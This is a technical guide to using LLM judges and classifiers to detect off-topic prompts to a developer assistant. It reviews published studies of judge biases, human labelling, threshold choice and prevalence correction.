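OpenAI offers a ready-made check, described in *Off Topic Prompts*, that works with an ordinary model. The operator describes the scope and sets a confidence threshold. The page gives no accuracy figures. In its example, the prompt is not flagged even though the confidence (0.85) is above the threshold (0.7), so it would be wise to first try a few prompts that are obviously on or off topic to find out what the confidence refers to.

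The best evidence on how well such models follow rules they haven't seen before concerns safety policies, which differ from intended context but present similar difficulties. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gave models a conversation and a policy with about 16 rules, and counted a response as correct only if it listed exactly the rules that the conversation broke. GPT-5.5 was correct in 54% of cases, and in 35% when the policies also had exceptions and conditions. The accuracy of GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, a guard model that accepts written policies, fell from 39% to 2% with the same change.

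That is a much stricter test than one yes-or-no question, so an operator shouldn't expect error rates like these, but the reasons for the errors are still relevant. Models often matched a word in the conversation to a word in a rule without checking whether the rule applied. When rules had exceptions, the guard model's score recovered to 42% once Zhang and colleagues had it judge one rule at a time, with the relevant parts of the policy already picked out. An operator who uses a guard model should keep the statement of intended context short, with few exceptions to its exclusions.

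Specially trained guard models may not do much better than a good general model. In *AdaGuard*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested guard models on policies that weren't in their own model's training data. Gemma 4 (26 billion parameters), a general open-weight model, had the highest F1, at 88.8%. The best version of their own, much smaller guard model reached 88.2%. More reasoning didn't always help. When another guard model went from little reasoning to a lot, its time per item rose from 8 to 63 seconds and its F1 fell from 86.7% to 77.7%.

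### Choosing a method

No published test compares all these methods on the same prompts, so the last column below can't rank them.

| Method | What the operator needs | Cost | Published result for off-topic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Eval | A statement, criterion and steps | One model request per prompt, or about 20 with sampling | 86% accuracy in one domain |
| Zero-shot question | A statement | One model request per prompt | F1 of 0.97 in one test, complete failure in another |
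| Trained classifier | Thousands of labelled pairs, which a model can write | About 0.03 seconds per prompt on a modest processor | F1 of 0.97 to 0.99 on synthetic prompts |
| Embedding distance | A statement and a cut-off | Very low | F1 of 0.59 |
| Guard model | A written criterion | Typically seconds per prompt | None for Granite Guardian |

The closest alternative to G-Eval is to ask a model directly whether a prompt is in context, and operators should probably try this first. It uses the same statement of intended context, takes a few minutes to set up, and did very well with a model that is now old. G-Eval's steps and weighted scores are worth adding only if they improve the results on the operator's own labelled prompts. They are most likely to help when many prompts are mixed or borderline, though nobody has tested this for intended context.

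A trained classifier is the better choice when the system has to block a prompt before the assistant answers, or when there is too much traffic to send every prompt to a large model. It is less suitable when the statement makes fine distinctions, such as allowing replies to code reviewers but not other letters. The Singapore classifiers were trained on broader differences, and teaching them finer ones would require new examples each time the operator changed the statement.

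Guard models and ordinary open-weight models are both worth trying for an operator who can't send users' prompts to an outside company. Embedding distance misses too many out-of-context prompts to be the only check, but it takes little enough compute to run over a large archive and pick out unusual prompts for someone to read.

An operator can also combine a classifier with a judge. In *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025), a small classifier decides the clear cases and passes a message to a language model only when it is uncertain. The language model either picks one of the classifier's most likely categories or labels the message out of scope. It learns to do this without out-of-scope examples, because the training method removes the correct category from the list for ordinary messages, which makes "out of scope" the right answer.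 For the developer assistant, the classifier could handle the duplicate rows and the landlord letter, and the judge would receive only prompts like the one about the laptop. The judge would never receive a prompt that the classifier confidently misclassifies, so the operator should also send it a random sample of the prompts the classifier decides alone.

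## Errors LLM judges make and how they appear in context scores

A judge that gives the same item the same score each time has *reliability*, but the score may still be wrong. *Validity* means that the score follows the quality it is supposed to measure.

Suppose a judge gives a high score to every prompt that contains the word "code". A letter to a landlord about the door code would get a 5 every time. The scores would be consistent but wrong, and averaging 20 samples wouldn't help because all 20 would contain the same mistake.

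LLM judges can be consistent and still biased. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models, most of them choices between two answers. Two of the models, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with their own earlier verdicts more than 95% of the time, but both favoured answers in one position, whatever the answers contained. With Qwen, one position won about 69% of comparisons when it should have won half. G-Eval scores one text at a time, so it avoids this bias, but scoring the text again would not reveal other biases either.

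### Edits that should and shouldn't change the score

A valid judge should change its verdict when an edit changes the quality being judged, and only then. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested seven judges on both requirements in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*.

The quality was whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Harmless edits changed the formatting, the formality or the order of the clauses. Meaningful edits made the claim broader or more certain, for example by turning "some" into "all" or deleting "may". Three people decided independently whether each edit made the claim go further, so no model set the standard. The researchers then calculated two shares:

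- **Invariance** is the share of harmless edits after which the judge's verdict stays the same.
- **Responsiveness**, which Chen and colleagues call construct sensitivity, is the share of meaningful edits after which the verdict changes.

Invariance averaged 0.945, but responsiveness averaged only 0.319. The table shows both scores for five of the seven judges, along with how often each judge gave the same grade when it graded the same text again.

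| Judge | Invariance | Responsiveness | Same grade on a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.68 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.98 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.97 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 was the best at detecting meaningful edits, even though its grades were the least repeatable. A ranking based only on repeat tests would have put it far below Llama 4 Scout, which missed nine in ten meaningful edits.

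The invariance is high partly because the researchers chose each judge's cut-off for turning grades into verdicts so that the verdict stayed the same after at least 90% of harmless edits. The responsiveness figure is more informative, but it comes from difficult cases, since deleting "may" is a subtle change. Telling a database question from a letter to a landlord should be much easier, so a context check should miss fewer than two-thirds of out-of-context prompts.

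Chen and colleagues also asked why earlier tests of judges hadn't revealed the problem. They trained simple programs to predict which of two answers a public test set marks as better, using only surface features such as length, punctuation and short runs of characters. Although these features don't show whether an answer is correct, the programs matched 55% to 67% of the labels, where guessing would match 50%. The highest figure was for MT-Bench, a collection of human votes on chatbot answers. In the test by Norman and colleagues, the best judges agreed with about 85% of MT-Bench votes, which is about 35 points better than guessing but only about 18 points better than a program that uses surface features alone.

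An operator's own test prompts can have the same weakness. If every out-of-context example is a long request for a letter and every in-context example is a one-line question, a judge could classify them all correctly by length alone.

Pairs of edits avoid this. The developer assistant's statement of intended context allows replies to code reviewers but excludes personal correspondence, so an operator could write:

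| Version | Prompt | Correct score (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Help me write a polite reply to my code reviewer. | 5 |
| Reworded | Could you draft a courteous answer to the person checking my code? | 5 |
| Moved out of context | Help me write a polite reply to my landlord. | 1 |

A judge that mostly reacts to wording would score both the rewording and the last version incorrectly. The score should stay the same for the rewording, even though nearly every word changes, and fall by four points for the last version, where the only change is the person who will get the reply.

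Suppose the operator writes 50 such sets. If the score stays the same for 47 of the rewordings, invariance is 0.94. If it falls to 1 or 2 for 30 of the out-of-context versions, responsiveness is 0.60, and the judge misses the other 20. The operator needs both figures, because a judge that gave every prompt a 5 would have perfect invariance but miss every out-of-context version.

### Small changes to the judge's instructions

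Trivial edits to the judge's prompt can also change its scores. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) studied this with seven judges in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, partly using G-Eval on SummEval summaries and Topical-Chat replies.

Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it separates a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Here each text takes the place of a student, and each version of the judge's prompt takes the place of a question. The model assumes that a text has an underlying quality θ, and that the chance of a score of at least k is

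P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β_k)))

The threshold β_k is the quality at which a text has an even chance of scoring k or more. The parameter α measures how sharply the judge separates texts on either side of that threshold. Each version of the prompt has its own α and thresholds, but a text's quality is the same in all of them. The method works on whole-number scores, so the results concern the digits judges write, not G-Eval's weighted averages.

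The study has two phases. Phase 1 tests consistency without human ratings. The researchers made three altered versions of each prompt: one with typing errors in five words, one with three extra line breaks, and one with five words replaced by synonyms. They then calculated two measures.

C_V measures prompt sensitivity. For each version of the prompt, the researchers took the texts that got the same score and measured how widely their estimated quality varied. C_V is the standard deviation of these measurements across versions, divided by their mean. The researchers treat values up to 0.10 as acceptable.

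Marginal reliability, written ρ, is the share of the variation in estimated quality that reflects differences between texts:

ρ = variance of estimated quality / (variance of estimated quality + average uncertainty)

The uncertainty here is the variance of each text's estimate. A ρ of 0.70, the lowest acceptable value, means 70% of the variation is real and 30% is measurement error.

On SummEval, only nine of the 28 combinations of judge and criterion met both standards. GPT-4o met them for relevance, consistency and fluency, but its C_V for coherence was 0.29. GPT-4o mini's C_V was excellent for relevance (0.04) but terrible for consistency (0.92). A judge that is steady on one criterion may be unsteady on another, so an operator can't assume that a judge with good results for coherence will also do well on intended context.

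C_V is also insensitive to uniform shifts in scores, which matters for monitoring. If a typing error lowered every score by one point, the same texts would still share a score, so C_V would hardly change, but a chart of average scores would drop by a full point. An operator who tries this test should also compare the average scores.

Phase 2 compares the judges with people. For summaries, the judges' quality estimates rose with the human scores, though on a different scale. For one set of edited images, they didn't rise steadily. On image tasks, the judges were again reliable but not valid, with ρ between 0.80 and 0.96 but almost no correlation between their scores and human scores.

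More detailed instructions generally lowered prompt sensitivity. For GPT-4o's naturalness scores, C_V fell from 0.28 to 0.10, and then to 0.01 when the judge also reasoned first. Reasoning had the opposite effect on GPT-4o mini, whose C_V rose for all five qualities. The rating scale mainly affected ρ, which was between 0.57 and 0.87 on a three-point scale and at least 0.90 on a five-point scale. A seven-point scale brought no consistent further gain, which gives some support for using a five-level rubric.

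### What a stronger judge or more votes can fix

A better model removes some errors. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, audited eight judges on four datasets. Four were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four were successive releases of MiniMax.

On LLMBar, a set of 419 answer pairs designed to mislead judges, the smallest Qwen3 model was right 46% of the time and the largest 68%. The smallest model changed its verdict in 32% of cases when the two answers swapped places, compared with 12% to 15% for the MiniMax models. Adding harmless filler to answers also swayed the judges, with a measured bias of 0.547 for the smallest model and about 0.13 for MiniMax.

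Upgrading to a larger or newer model didn't reliably help. Moving from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters brought a clear gain on two datasets, but no other upgrade did, including those between MiniMax releases. Two other models served as references. No model was best on all four datasets.

Asking the same judge several times helped even less. If errors were independent, a majority of five votes from a judge that is right 80% of the time would be right 94% of the time. But in this audit, the correlation between a model's errors was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax, where 1 would mean that all the votes were right or wrong together. Using five votes instead of one raised the smallest model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Panels of different models also gained less than they would have if their errors were independent.

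G-Eval's 20 samples have the same limit, since they make the average score more precise but can't remove an error they share.

Yang and colleagues also found a fault in their own software. In an experiment where two judges debated, the program counted a first verdict it couldn't read as a vote for answer A and didn't record that it had done this. The researchers therefore couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from debate. An operator should store the judge's raw output and whether the software could read it, since a default score would otherwise look like a real one.

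### Preference for machine-written text

Some errors bias scores in a known direction. The evidence comes from judges that rated quality, safety or search relevance, so the effects on context scores are inferences.

The first of these biases appeared in the original G-Eval tests, where GPT-4 favoured GPT-3.5's summaries even when people didn't. Liu and colleagues suggested two reasons. Good summaries are hard to compare, and the people who rated these barely agreed with each other (0.07 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The model may also use the same criteria to write summaries as to judge them. The differences were small, with all average scores between 3.75 and 4.

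Later work makes it doubtful that judges mainly prefer their own writing. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between human-written and machine-written descriptions of products, papers and films. All five favoured machine-written text. They chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, compared with 36% for people. But a model's preference for its own text was only 1.9 percentage points stronger than its general taste would predict, a difference that could be due to chance. The models date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin also has some commercial interest in the question, as the head of a company that measures how AI systems describe brands.

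Other evidence suggests that judges modestly favour related models. Awuni and colleagues, whose work Żatuchin reviews, found that judges from four open-weight families scored models from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 points higher. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) also reports that judges, except Claude Sonnet, favour their own family's text. It found that changing only the supposed author's name changed the scores, so the operator should keep the assistant's name out of what the judge reads.

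This bias should matter most when the judge scores answers. If the same assistant writes all of them, the bias raises every score by a similar amount and the trend is still usable. But if the operator replaces the assistant, scores could jump because the judge rates the new model's style more highly, even though the answers cover the same subjects as before. Prompt scores could shift more gradually for the same reason if developers started using another model to draft prompts.

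Switching to a judge from a different company would probably reduce self-preference only partly. According to *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), judges give higher ratings to text they find predictable, whoever wrote it, and much machine-written text is predictable to all of them. Researchers have had more success removing differences in style. In work that Żatuchin reviews, Z.-Y. Chen and colleagues rewrote both answers in one style before judging, which cut self-preference by a third to a half. In monitoring, this would require an extra model request for every item, and the rewriting could remove the line that was out of context.

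### Length and style

Whether researchers find that judges still favour long texts depends on the test. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation (below 0.011 for all 21 judges) between the difference in two answers' lengths and the judge's choice. Yang and colleagues found a clear effect when they added filler. Both results can be true, because the answers in an ordinary test set differ in many ways besides length, while filler changes little else. The invariance figure of 0.945 doesn't resolve this, because Chen and colleagues had to drop both kinds of edit that made sentences longer when human readers couldn't agree on whether they were harmless.

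The closest evidence on context checks comes from search, where a judge decides whether a passage is relevant to a query. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) used a model to shorten and lengthen passages, then had four small open-weight judges score them. Shortening consistently lowered relevance scores. Lengthening raised the scores of passages that had scored low, but sometimes lowered the scores of highly relevant ones. Switching between active and passive voice made little difference. Only a model checked that the rewritten passages kept their meaning, so some shortened passages may have lost the detail that made them relevant.

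Length could affect the scores of both prompts and answers. Terse requests such as "Fix this" would score too low, and long, well-organised ones too high. If the operator added an "Explain" button that sends a three-word prompt with the selected code, the average score might fall that week even though everyone was still asking about code. Plotting average prompt length next to the average score would make this easy to spot.

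Using a stronger judge is the remedy with the best evidence, though it reduced the effect of filler without removing it. Telling the judge to ignore length is easy, but none of these studies tested that.

### Technical vocabulary that passes for relevance

When rating search results, LLM judges can also mistake matching words for relevance. Yu and colleagues added one sentence to passages that were irrelevant to a query. When the sentence contained the query's words but no useful information, some judges raised their scores. Most judges gave a middling score, and rarely the highest one, when the sentence answered the query without using any of the query's words.

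Both errors could easily occur with the developer assistant. A request for a poem about PostgreSQL mentions a listed subject and might score too high. "Why am I getting every customer twice?" is a good database question that might score too low because it contains no technical words. The judge is probably more likely to make these errors on prompts than on answers, since an answer usually makes clear what kind of help it gives.

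Larger models make this mistake too. In *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026), people rated GPT-5 mini's verdicts, and their ratings agreed well with the judge overall (a correlation of 0.82). Most disagreements came from superficial keyword matching or leniency.

The judges in the search study tended to be lenient. On a four-level relevance scale, they scored 45% to 67% of passages higher than people had, and only 5% to 12% lower. If context checks behave similarly, a judge will pass out-of-context prompts more often than it flags in-context ones, and the chart will understate how many prompts are out of context.

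G-Eval's token probabilities may not reveal these mistakes. The four judges gave their chosen scores about the same probability when they wrongly called a passage relevant as when they were right. For Qwen 3 8B, the average was 0.976 in the wrong cases and 0.977 in the right ones. A high probability for one score is therefore poor evidence that the score is correct, at least with small models.

Yu and colleagues recommend yes-or-no labels because the judges overrated fewer passages that way (19% to 45%). In the same data, however, the judges overrated even fewer when they used four levels and the researchers then counted the top two as relevant. A judge can apparently use the lower middle level for passages that merely mention the subject. This is a reason to try the five-level rubric with a cut-off before settling on a yes-or-no question.

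No one has tested a remedy for keyword matching in context checks. Given the mixed but encouraging results in OffTopicEval, the most promising remedy is the evaluation step that makes the judge list what the user wants before it reads the statement.

People can also write text to sway a judge. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) cites a case where a model called an irrelevant document "perfectly relevant".

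### Languages and dialects

LLM judges can score the same content differently in different languages. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave judges the same questions and answers in 23 languages, using professional translations checked by people. Average scores differed by about half a point on a 1–5 scale, with Hindi and Hebrew near the top and Italian, French and Spanish near the bottom.

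Judges gave higher scores to text in languages they knew less well. This is partly because they tended to score a text higher when they were less certain about it. Newer models also showed the effect, with a gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring languages of about 0.6 points for GPT-4.1 mini and up to 1.28 for Qwen3-32B with reasoning.

A standard check would miss this because the models were usually right about which of two answers in the same language was better, even when they scored all the answers in that language too high. The high scores distort results when all languages share a single cut-off. One scoring model accepted 23% of English answers and 67% of Ukrainian ones, although the content was the same.

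The judges in this study rated quality and safety, but a similar shift seems likely in context scores for both prompts and answers. Suppose Hindi prompts score half a point too high, and a new office raises their share of the traffic from 10% to 40%. The average score would rise by 0.15 points with no change in what people ask for, which is enough to offset the drop if nearly 4% of all prompts moved from a 5 to a 1.

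The natural remedy is a separate cut-off for each language, but the software must identify the language correctly. Zhou and colleagues tried this with prompts that mixed English and Hindi, and a standard tool labelled 44% of them as English. The share of answers that passed was 75% instead of the intended 50%. Developers often mix languages this way because error messages and commands are usually in English, whatever the language of the rest of the prompt.

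Changing the judge's instructions isn't a general solution either. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) concludes that operators have to validate both the judge and the prompting method in each language. The checklist in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) asks researchers to state which languages they validated. An operator can start by translating 50 labelled prompts and comparing the scores, and charting scores for each common language separately.

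Zhou and colleagues didn't test dialects. A judge might treat an unfamiliar dialect like a less familiar language and score it too high, or mistake it for careless writing and score it too low. An operator could get some idea of which happens by rewriting a few test prompts in the dialects staff use.

### What the judge's reasons are worth

Many G-Eval libraries return a reason with each score, such as "The user asks for personal correspondence, which the statement excludes." The judge model generates this reason as it would any other text, so even a sensible reason can have little to do with how the model reached the score.

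A reason that a judge writes after its score can't have influenced the score, and a reason written first may leave out other things that influenced it. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), whose work Chen and colleagues cite, found that judges followed irrelevant information attached to a text and never acknowledged it. A reason can also contradict the verdict, as Claude Haiku 4.5's did when it applied Han and Kim's negatively worded medical criterion.

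An operator can test a judge's stated reason by changing the part of the prompt it mentions. Suppose the judge gives "Write a polite email to my landlord about the door code" a 4, with the reason that the user wants help with code. If the score drops to 1 when "door code" becomes "door lock", the reason was probably accurate, and the word "code" caused the error. If the score stays at 4, something else produced it. Reasons still help with sorting flagged prompts into rough groups and finding lines of the statement that the judge seems to misread, but a person should read the prompts before changing anything.

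## Checking the judge against human labels and setting a threshold

An operator can learn how often the judge makes such errors only by comparing its scores with people's decisions on prompts from the same system. The work goes in this order:

1. Draw a random sample of real prompts.
2. Add extra prompts with low and middling scores, and record each prompt's chance of selection.
3. Have at least two people label every prompt as in or out of context, using the statement of intended context and without seeing the judge's score.
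4. Measure how well the labellers agree.
5. Settle the disputes, and amend the statement wherever its wording caused one.
6. Split the labelled prompts in two. Use one part to adjust the judge's instructions and choose a threshold, and keep the other unseen for the final test.

If an operator changes the instructions after the final test, the next test needs new prompts, because the old prompts have influenced the design.

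### Sampling and labelling

Most prompts to a working assistant are in context, so a small random sample may contain hardly any out-of-context prompts. The judge's scores help find them. Suppose the developer assistant gets 50,000 prompts in a week, the judge scores each from 1 to 5, and the operator has time to label 600.

| Judge's score | Prompts | Labelled | Out of context | Prompts per label | Estimated total out of context |
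|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | 1,000 | 100 | 90 | 10 | 900 |
| 2 up to 3 | 1,000 | 100 | 50 | 10 | 500 |
| 3 up to 4 | 3,000 | 100 | 20 | 30 | 600 |
| 4 or above | 45,000 | 300 | 2 | 150 | 300 |
| **Total** | **50,000** | **600** | **162** | | **2,300** |

In the labelled set, 27% of prompts are out of context, mostly because of how the operator chose them. Weighting each label by the number of prompts it represents gives an estimate of 2,300 out-of-context prompts in 50,000, or 4.6%, with a margin of error of about 1.0 percentage point. If the operator had labelled 600 prompts chosen at random, the margin would be about 1.7 points.

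Pinterest measures policy violations in a similar way, as Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. Its system draws a daily sample in which widely seen and risky items have a higher chance of selection, then weights each sampled item by the inverse of that chance. It uses the risk score only for sampling, not as a label.

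The reweighting also matters for error rates. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) spread its human checks evenly across the judge's score levels, deliberately including many borderline cases. It warns that the resulting agreement figures describe that sample, not the judge's ordinary output.

High-scoring prompts need human labels too, even though nearly all of them are fine. In this example, people found two misses among the 300 prompts they labeled in the top band, which implies about 300 missed prompts in the whole band. The 95% confidence interval for that rate is 0.2% to 2.4%, so the true number could be between about 80 and 1,080. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) recommends fewer human reviews where the judge predicts human labels well, which saves labels when the groups are of similar size. But here the top band holds 90% of the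 traffic, so estimating the overall rate as precisely as possible would mean putting about 390 of the 600 labels there.

Some researchers instead choose prompts by how likely the judge is to get them wrong. One strategy that Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested in *Large Language Model Hacking* samples texts in proportion to their predicted chance of error and mixes in 10% at random. An operator should always label some randomly chosen prompts, because a judge can be confidently wrong.

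Labellers should work from the same instructions as the judge. In *Tiny Moves* (2026), two people received exactly the same prompt as the model, and neither could see the other's labels or the model's. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a form that showed the judge's verdict, and acknowledges that this biases people towards it. *Tiny Moves* counted an error only when both people flagged it. In a context check, that rule would label every disputed prompt in-context, so all the judge's flags on those prompts would look like mistakes.

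### When people disagree

Cohen's kappa is the usual measure of agreement between two labellers. It allows for the agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Commey reports that people commonly treat values above 0.6 as substantial agreement and suggests revising the instructions if kappa is below 0.4.

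Those cut-offs should be applied carefully when out-of-context prompts are rare. If two people each flag 2% of prompts and agree on 98% of all prompts, chance agreement is 96.1% and kappa is only 0.49. If each had flagged half the prompts, the same 98% agreement would give a kappa of 0.96. The low kappa is still informative, because the two people agreed on only a third of the prompts that either of them flagged. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that can be used with three or more labellers.

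Many disagreements between labellers come from ambiguity in the statement of intended context. One labeller may treat "Write a joke for the release notes" as technical documentation and another as entertainment, and both readings are consistent with the statement. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) argues that items in many rating tasks, including relevance, have more than one correct rating, depending on how people read the instructions. Because the operator wrote the statement, they can decide whether the joke request is within the intended context.

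Some prompts will remain disputed, and they limit how well any judge can do. Suppose 2% of prompts are plainly out of context and another 2% are so unclear that labellers decide them at random, marking half as out of context. People then label 3% of all prompts out of context. A judge that catches every plain case and guesses at random on the unclear ones will flag 2.5 of those 3 percentage points, or 83%. Better instructions won't reliably raise that figure, because the labels on the unclear prompts follow no pattern the judge could match.

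He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, measured this limit on texts from software development. Six people had rated each of 400 commit messages, short notes describing a code change, on a scale from 0 to 4. Their ratings differed by two points or more for nearly half the messages. The researchers compared each person's ratings with the median of the other five, and each judge's ratings with the median of all six. Overall, the best judges from earlier studies agreed with the median less well than a person did. Using Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently improve agreement.

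He et al. found that the method of comparison could explain why some judges had seemed to beat people on disputed items. When they put a person in the judge's place on disputed code summaries, that person appeared to have the same advantage. Items count as disputed because their raters disagree, so those raters are bound to look bad beside anyone else. An operator should therefore score each labeller against the others and report that figure next to the judge's, both for all prompts and for the disputed ones.

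### Choosing a threshold

A threshold turns scores into flags. If the operator flags every prompt with a score below 3, the reweighted labels give this table for the week:

| | Out of context | In context | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,400 | 600 | 2,000 |
| Not flagged | 900 | 47,100 | 48,000 |
| **Total** | **2,300** | **47,700** | **50,000** |

*Sensitivity*, or recall, is the share of out-of-context prompts that the judge flags, here 1,400 of 2,300, or 61%. *Specificity* is the share of in-context prompts that it does not flag, 47,100 of 47,700, or 98.7%. *Precision* is the share of flags that are correct, 1,400 of 2,000, or 70%. Kappa between the judge and the labels is 0.64.

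Raising the threshold catches more out-of-context prompts but also causes more false flags:

| Flag scores below | Flags | Missed | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision | Kappa | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 1,400 | 39% | 99.8% | 90% | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 900 | 61% | 98.7% | 70% | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 5,000 | 300 | 87% | 93.7% | 40% | 0.52 | 0.81 |

Raising the threshold from 3 to 4 finds another 600 out-of-context prompts but also adds 2,400 false flags. Accuracy doesn't help in choosing a threshold, because it is 97% for both of the lower two and would be 95.4% for a judge that never flagged anything.

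Youden's J, in the last column, is sensitivity + specificity − 1. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for choosing both judges and thresholds. If the true rate of out-of-context prompts changes, the flagged rate changes by J times as much, so with a J of 0.5 the flagged rate rises only half as much as the true rate. Unlike accuracy, precision and kappa, J doesn't depend on how common out-of-context prompts are. Balanced accuracy ranks judges exactly as J does. In simulations, choosing a judge by balanced accuracy picked the best of three 75% of the time, compared with 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1.

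But their simulated rates ran from 1% to 50%, and J is less suitable when out-of-context prompts are rare. It ignores the number of false flags, which take time to read and add random variation to a chart. With the figures above, detecting a given rise would take about 28% more scored prompts at a threshold of 4 than at 3, although J is higher at 4. An operator with plenty of traffic can ignore that difference. If someone has to read every flag, 2,000 a week may be too many, and the threshold should depend on how many that person can read.

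DeepEval's default pass mark of 0.5 is the same for every criterion, so it is only a starting point. The threshold that works best on one set of labels will look slightly better on those labels than on new prompts, so Collot and colleagues advise choosing it on separate labelled data.

### How many out-of-context examples are enough

The confidence interval for sensitivity depends on how many of the labeled prompts are out of context. The table shows Wilson intervals, which work well in small samples, for a judge that catches 86% of out-of-context prompts.

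| Out-of-context prompts | Caught | 95% interval for sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 43 | 74% to 93% |
| 100 | 86 | 78% to 91% |
| 200 | 172 | 81% to 90% |
| 400 | 344 | 82% to 89% |

Around 200 examples give a useful interval, and 100 are enough for a first look. If only 2% of prompts are out of context, finding 200 of those would take about 10,000 labels on a random sample.

A smaller sample of human labels can still show that a judge is very bad. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compared the built-in judge of a food-ordering assistant with a careful human review. In one batch, the judge's pass-or-fail check caught 2 of 9 recurring problems (interval for the catch rate: 6% to 55%). In another, it caught none of 23 defects (0% to 14%). The judge's written notes mentioned many such problems, but the software never used the notes in that check. An operator should therefore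 test the output that triggers an alarm.

Comparing two judges takes more labels than testing one. Commey suggests 400 to 600 cases per version to detect a difference of five percentage points. That is about right for pass rates of 90% and 95%, but distinguishing sensitivities of 80% and 85% takes about 900 out-of-context prompts for each judge. Scoring the same prompts with both judges usually reduces the number needed.

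These intervals assume that the labelled out-of-context prompts are a random sample of all out-of-context prompts. If the operator sampled by score band instead, a bootstrap gives a better interval. The software redraws the labelled prompts at random within each band, allowing repeats, and recalculates the sensitivity. It repeats this a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. In the 600-label example, uncertainty about the top band alone means that the sensitivity at a threshold of 3 could be anywhere from 45% to 67%.

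### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose that G-Eval's sensitivity and specificity both equalled its accuracy in the GAF-Guard test, 0.86, and that 2% of prompts were out of context. Of 10,000 prompts, 200 would be out of context and 9,800 in context. The judge would correctly flag 172 of the 200 and wrongly flag 14% of the 9,800, or 1,372. It would flag 1,544 prompts, or 15.4% of the total, and only about 11% of those flags would be right.

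In-context prompts are 49 times as common, so the false flags outnumber the correct ones. For half the flags to be right at the same sensitivity, specificity would have to be about 98.2%. Dobi and colleagues give a more extreme example from content moderation. If 0.1% of items break a rule and the labelling model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of its positive labels are wrong. They therefore adjust their prompts mainly to reduce false positives.

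This judge's uncorrected flag rate would be nearly eight times the true out-of-context rate, 15.4% instead of 2%. It would also understate change, rising only to 16.9% if the true rate doubled to 4%.

### Correcting the rate

The *Rogan–Gladen correction*, which dates from 1978 and comes from medical testing, works backwards from the flagged rate to the true one:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

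In the example, (0.1544 + 0.86 − 1) / (0.86 + 0.86 − 1) = 0.0144 / 0.72 = 0.02, which is the true rate of 2%. The correction applies to the overall rate and can't show which flags are wrong.

The correction works perfectly here because the error rates are exactly right. If the operator's labels had put specificity at 0.87, the corrected rate would be 3.3%. At 0.85 it would be 0.6%, and at 0.84 it would be below zero. Measuring specificity to within one percentage point takes about 4,600 in-context labels, so a correction based on a few hundred would be almost useless at this prevalence. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* estimated specificity for one catalogue from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. The correction also fails when the judge flags nothing, as happened to Zhang and colleagues, because a flagged rate of zero doesn't show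 how much the judge missed.

At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues normally report the uncorrected rate. They apply the correction when the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the model's bias approaches the smallest change they want to detect. In the example, the false positive rate is nine-tenths of the measured rate, so reporting the uncorrected rate would be indefensible.

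*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how to calculate a confidence interval for the corrected rate that includes uncertainty about the judge's error rates as well as about the traffic. In one of its examples, about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 percentage points wide, which is adequate for a rate near 30% but too wide to be useful for one near 2%. The paper also shows how to divide the labels. The best split for the judge in the example is about 5.5 in-context labels for each out-of-context one, because false flags contribute most of the uncertainty. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) is a good example to follow. It reports the counts behind its error rates (61 of 70 and 91 of 94), sets negative results to zero, and varies the error rates along with the data in its bootstrap.

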